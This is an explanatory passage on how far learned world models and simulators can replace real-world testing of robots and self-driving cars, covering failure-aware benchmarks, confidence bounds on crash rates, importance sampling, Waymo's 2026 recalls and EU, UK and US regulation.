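People who record robot demonstrations mostly record successes. If the gripper closes and the object rises in 99 recordings out of 100, a network that always predicts the object will rise is right 99% of the time. But it is wrong about the failed grasps, which are the cases that separate a good policy from a bad one. Singh's simulators of a four-legged robot had a similar problem because their training data contained no falls.

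*DreamTrue* (2026) tested for this error by taking 240 sequences of actions from four policies and generating a video for each. It then compared the outcomes with those of the same actions in an ordinary simulator. The standard world model often showed a successful grasp where the real result was a failure. The line that best fits its predictions is

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

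so a policy that never succeeds would get a predicted success rate of almost 9%. Additional training, which the paper calls counterfactual, cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Since the outcomes came from a simulator, the experiment shows that the model learned to imitate that simulator better, and a test on hardware would still be necessary.

Driving recordings have a similar gap, because careful drivers seldom swerve into oncoming traffic or run onto the pavement. A less obvious problem is that people choose their actions for reasons a camera may miss.

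Suppose a car records 1,000 encounters with other cars at a junction. In 300 of them, the other driver is willing to give way and nods, and the recording car's driver sees the nod and pulls out 285 times (95%). In the remaining 700, the other car does not stop, and the recording car's driver pulls out only 35 times (5%). The other car therefore gives way in 285 of the 320 recorded cases in which the recording car pulls out, or 89%.

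A network that can't detect the nod learns that pulling out usually makes other cars stop. A policy that always pulls out will then look much safer in testing than it is, because other cars give way 89% of the time in the generated world but only 30% of the time at the real junction.

The crossing car that stops in BirdDreams could be a realistic reaction or an error of this kind, and it's impossible to tell which from the video alone. Some BirdDreams runs end in a collision, so other cars don't always give way. Seo and colleagues show that the same manoeuvre can lead to a crash with one random starting point and not with another. That variety helps estimate risk only if crashes occur about as often as they would on the road. Engineers could check this by collecting real cases in which a car pulled out abruptly and counting how often the other driver braked.

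### Checking consequences instead of pictures

Such errors can have almost no effect on measures of image quality. If a cup slips from the gripper in the last 10 frames of a 300-frame video, a model that shows the robot holding the cup to the end predicts the wrong outcome but still gets 97% of the frames right.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, built a test that gives priority to the outcome. They recorded real robots doing eight kinds of task, including attempts that failed, and had world models generate what would happen from the same starting images. More than 100 teams had submitted models to a related contest. From these the researchers took 324,000 short generated segments, joined them into complete attempts of about 20 to 30 segments each, and had people score each attempt:

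| | Video is stable and realistic | Video is distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as the real robot | 3 | 2 |
| Different outcome | 1 | 0 |

A video that looks unrealistic but shows the right outcome thus scores higher than a realistic one that shows the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues found that a model's usefulness for judging policies depended mostly on whether it followed the robot's actions consistently over long runs, and less on how realistic its video looked over short ones.

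### What learned models add

The best argument for learned world models is that nobody can write equations for everything a robot meets. Programmers would struggle to describe how a pedestrian hesitates at a kerb, how snow changes a street or how a half-open bag folds, but recordings contain many examples. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) points out that a general-purpose robot must be tested in an enormous number of combinations of tasks and places. A hand-built simulator needs a new model for each new object, whereas Choromanski and colleagues could add an object by editing a picture.

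Learned models can also improve with more data, without anyone rewriting them, although more data doesn't always help. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) compares two models that predict touch as well as images, one of which also learned from recordings of human touch. The model with human data had an average correlation of 0.844 with real robot scores, compared with 0.646 for the other. But the gain came from a single task, placing shoes. On the other two tasks, the model without human data did slightly better. Ma and colleagues also found that both the amount of data and the balance between general video and robot recordings mattered.

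At least one company, comma.ai, already uses such a model to train a product. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the driver-assistance company reports that it trains driving policies in simulation, using either a learned world model or altered recordings, and that this work is part of version 0.10 of its software, openpilot. The world model also receives images from later in the recording and has to generate a scene that leads up to them. In one example, a traffic light turns green because it was green in the later image. That may be harmless in training, but testing whether a car obeys traffic lights would require lights that change independently of the recorded drive.

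Hand-built simulators still have advantages for testing. An engineer can set the friction of a floor to 0.3 and then to 0.6, but a video model has no such number to change, so domain randomisation of the physics is much harder. A physics engine also records every position and force, so a program can detect a collision without interpreting a video. Researchers could trace the can that flew out of a basket to a fault in PhysX's code and correct it, but there is no comparable line of code to fix when a cup vanishes from a generated video.

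Learned world models and hand-built simulators also differ in how much computing they need. OmniDreams needs 16 high-end graphics processors to generate four camera views in real time, and Basant and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction takes much less computing. Physics simulators can simulate thousands of walking robots at once.

A learned model can replace a hand-built simulator for some jobs, such as comparing policies on short handling tasks or searching for dangerous behaviour that engineers then confirm on the robot. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that depend on precise contact or on how other drivers respond to an unusual manoeuvre. Dividing the work between an ordinary program and a neural network, as OmniDreams does, avoids some of the problems. The program tracks where everything is and the network draws the scene, so a car stays in the simulator's records even if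 the network fails to draw it.

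## How much road driving can simulation replace?

Serious crashes are so rare that a self-driving car can go years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. That is the main reason carmakers want simulation to replace some road driving. How much it would have to replace depends on how many crash-free miles it takes to show that serious crashes are rare.

If all miles are alike and independent, and a car fails at a rate of p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is e^(−pn), the formula McBride and colleagues applied to the Urban Challenge cars. Once a car has driven n miles without a failure, we can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. The borderline rate satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three: after n miles without a failure, we can say with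 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Stanley's 418 clean miles before DARPA's qualifying event therefore showed a failure rate below 0.0072 per mile, or one every 139 miles. At that rate, the chance of driving another 132 miles without a failure is e^(−0.0072 × 132), or 39%. Stanley's real chance of finishing the race may have been much higher, but the record established only that it was at least 39%. Establishing a chance of at least 90% would have taken about 3,750 clean miles, and even that result would hold only if the race was like the practice.

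### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

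Waymo's fleet is much larger than 100 cars. According to the company's safety page, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total six months earlier was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July, but it would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion.

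The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Waymo's page doesn't list deaths separately. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is 55 fewer. These figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Up to three of them could have been fatal, and the count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. The table shows how much this matters, treating each fatal crash as one death:

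| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate that fits the record, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

So Waymo's mileage can't yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, but that rate includes rural roads and freeways, which also makes the comparison imprecise.

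The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. If we take the human figure of 58 as exact, three crashes give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 15% of the human rate. In insurance data, which come from a separate source, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison requires mileage that only some operators publish, so outsiders can't repeat it for every company.

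Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways, so these results are weak evidence about freeway driving. The miles also come from several generations of hardware and many versions of the software. A new version has driven no public miles before its release, so evidence about it has to come from tests. Simulation can reuse the old miles by putting the new software into situations that earlier cars or human drivers encountered.

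### Replaying crashes with a different driver

Police records contain many more serious crashes than any test fleet will have. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, a team at Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software and reran the crash in simulation. In two-vehicle crashes, they could do this twice, once replacing the driver who started the conflict and once replacing the driver who had to respond.

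The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. Many fatal crashes begin with someone speeding or running a red light, and software that obeys the rules removes that cause. The 39 simulations in which it replaced the other driver are therefore more informative. The software avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another car hit it from behind, were unchanged.

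A later Waymo study compared the company's software with a tougher benchmark, a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. In the responding role, the modeled driver prevented 62.5% of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes, and Waymo's software prevented 75%. Most of the benefit in these crashes therefore came from paying attention, which few human drivers do all the time.

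Reconstruction measures only how many human crashes the software would avoid. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and the software would avoid 90 of them but cause 20 new ones. Its real total would be 30, but the reconstructions would show only 10. An archive of human crashes would not have contained the collision between Talos and Skynet, which happened after a phantom obstacle made Skynet back up in a junction.

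### Making rare events common

Another way to stretch real evidence is to make dangerous events more frequent in the simulator than on the road, and then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in normal traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. Let F(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. After N simulated trips, the estimated crash rate is

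(1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The estimate weights each simulated crash by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of its situation x in normal traffic and q(x) is the probability in the simulator. The estimate is right on average because q(x) times p(x)/q(x) is p(x).

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in one of every 100 such cases, so it crashes once in a million trips. An ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce 100 crashes, roughly enough to estimate the crash rate to within 20%. If the simulated driver instead cuts in on half of all trips, about 20,000 trips will produce 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, which is 5,000 times fewer trips. Each crash then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is again one in a million.

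The method also reduces the road driving needed, because engineers have to observe only cut-ins on the road, not crashes. A million real trips would include about 100 cut-ins, or one in every 10,000 trips. But the estimate is accurate only if that frequency is. If drivers cut in on one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not correct it.

Choosing q is harder for real traffic, where a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when a simulated driver should do something dangerous and what it should do. Nearly every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and useless for training such a network, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.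 They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speedup applied to estimating death rates, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

That condition is hard to meet, because the weights require a believable p for rare behaviour. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, addressed this problem in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. They trained simulated traffic on recordings of real roads and checked that it had crashes and near misses about as often as real traffic did. Such a check is possible at a busy roundabout where cameras record many near misses, but it is much harder for events that happen once in a hundred million miles.

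More recent work applies the same idea to training. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, a Chinese trade-press column by 具身研习社 (2026), reports that Feng's group at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan has studied a "seesaw effect", in which training makes a car safer in some situations and less safe in others. The group's remedy is to train on the most valuable failures. The column also describes World Engine, a system from the University of Hong Kong and partners that finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variations for testing and further training. Because of the seesaw effect, engineers have to rerun the old tests as well as the new one after a repair.

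### Events with zero probability

If a situation has zero probability in the model, trips drawn from the model will never include it, however many are simulated. Importance sampling doesn't help. Even if the sampling distribution q makes the situation appear, its weight is 0/q(x), so any crash it causes adds nothing to the estimate.

Suppose one real trip in a million encounters a flooded road, and the car drives into the water half the time, causing 500 failures per billion trips. A simulator without floods could run a billion trips and record no failures. The rule of three would then give a failure rate below 3 per billion. That is correct for the simulator, but the real rate is more than 160 times higher. Waymo reports tens of billions of miles in simulation, but a mileage total cannot show how many real situations the simulator leaves out.

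An engineer who thinks of floods can add one to the simulation by hand and test the car's response without knowing how often floods happen. But simulation can't match road driving for exposing the car to situations nobody has thought of, because road driving samples from the real world whether or not anyone has described it.

Statistics can give a rough idea of how much is still missing from a simulator's list of situations. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a fleet drives a million miles and meets 40 kinds of strange event once each, the chance of a new kind in the next mile is about 40 in a million, or one every 25,000 miles. The estimate depends on how finely someone divides events into kinds,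 and it doesn't show which kinds are dangerous. But if it stops falling as the fleet drives more miles, the simulator's list is still far from complete.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls concern ordinary hazards. The filings show which situations a test would have had to cover, but they don't describe the company's simulations, so outsiders can't tell from them whether a simulator lacked those situations or included them and produced the wrong result.

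On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it kept the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This kind of restriction improves test coverage by removing a situation from the cars' driving rather than by adding it to a test.

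Driving into closed freeway lanes was a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs that closed a ramp, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A simulated closure with clear signs and no other traffic might reveal neither fault.

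The 13 entries also occurred on three days, so they are not 13 independent events. All the cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to as well. The rule of three assumes independent miles, but a thousand cars passing the same roadworks provide less evidence than a thousand cars each passing different roadworks.

Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a further recall, of 4,488 vehicles, after eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made another change on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.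 Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed with cones for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and it took its cars off freeways while it looked for a remedy.

It isn't clear whether the autumn and spring incidents had the same causes, or how many closures the cars handled correctly in between. Still, whatever evidence supported the June update did not rule out further entries. The rule of three suggests that to show a car goes wrong at fewer than one closure in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 closures without an error, with signs, cones and traffic varied enough to be typical of real ones.

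Two other cases raise similar doubts about repairs. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether an update in late 2025 stopped Waymo's cars from driving past stopped school buses. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo announced that the update was in place. The second November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Police officers and obstructed views are both common, but the problem occurred only when the two coincided at the wrong moment.

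### What regulators ask for

European rules treat the simulator itself as something to examine. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to submit virtual tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible. It asks about five properties, which also appear in UN guidelines on validating automated driving:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
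- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training its users need and how well the manufacturer manages its use
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the assessment, within the conditions where the vehicle will drive

The manufacturer has to verify the code, find out which inputs affect the results most, compare the results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, similarly requires manufacturers to show that their simulation is valid for the given scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests.

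These requirements cover most of what can go wrong when engineers use simulated results to predict how a vehicle will behave on the road. Checking correctness is largely verification, while checking accuracy and fitness for purpose is validation. The requirements are weakest on completeness, because a manufacturer can compare simulation with reality only in scenarios someone has chosen. The UN guidelines partly compensate by combining virtual tests with track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety work and monitoring of vehicles in service. Under that approach, simulation can replace many individual tests but not the whole assessment.

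The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent human drivers. It doesn't specify how many real or simulated miles a vehicle must be tested for. The government has been aiming to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so how much weight British regulators give simulation will depend largely on rules and guidance still to come.

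In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires their simulators to pass a credibility test. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and can investigate defects once the cars are on the road. In both of its filings, Waymo treated the behaviour as a safety defect and left blank the space for a federal safety standard that the vehicles failed to meet.

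States can also restrict where the cars drive. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department did so because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place.
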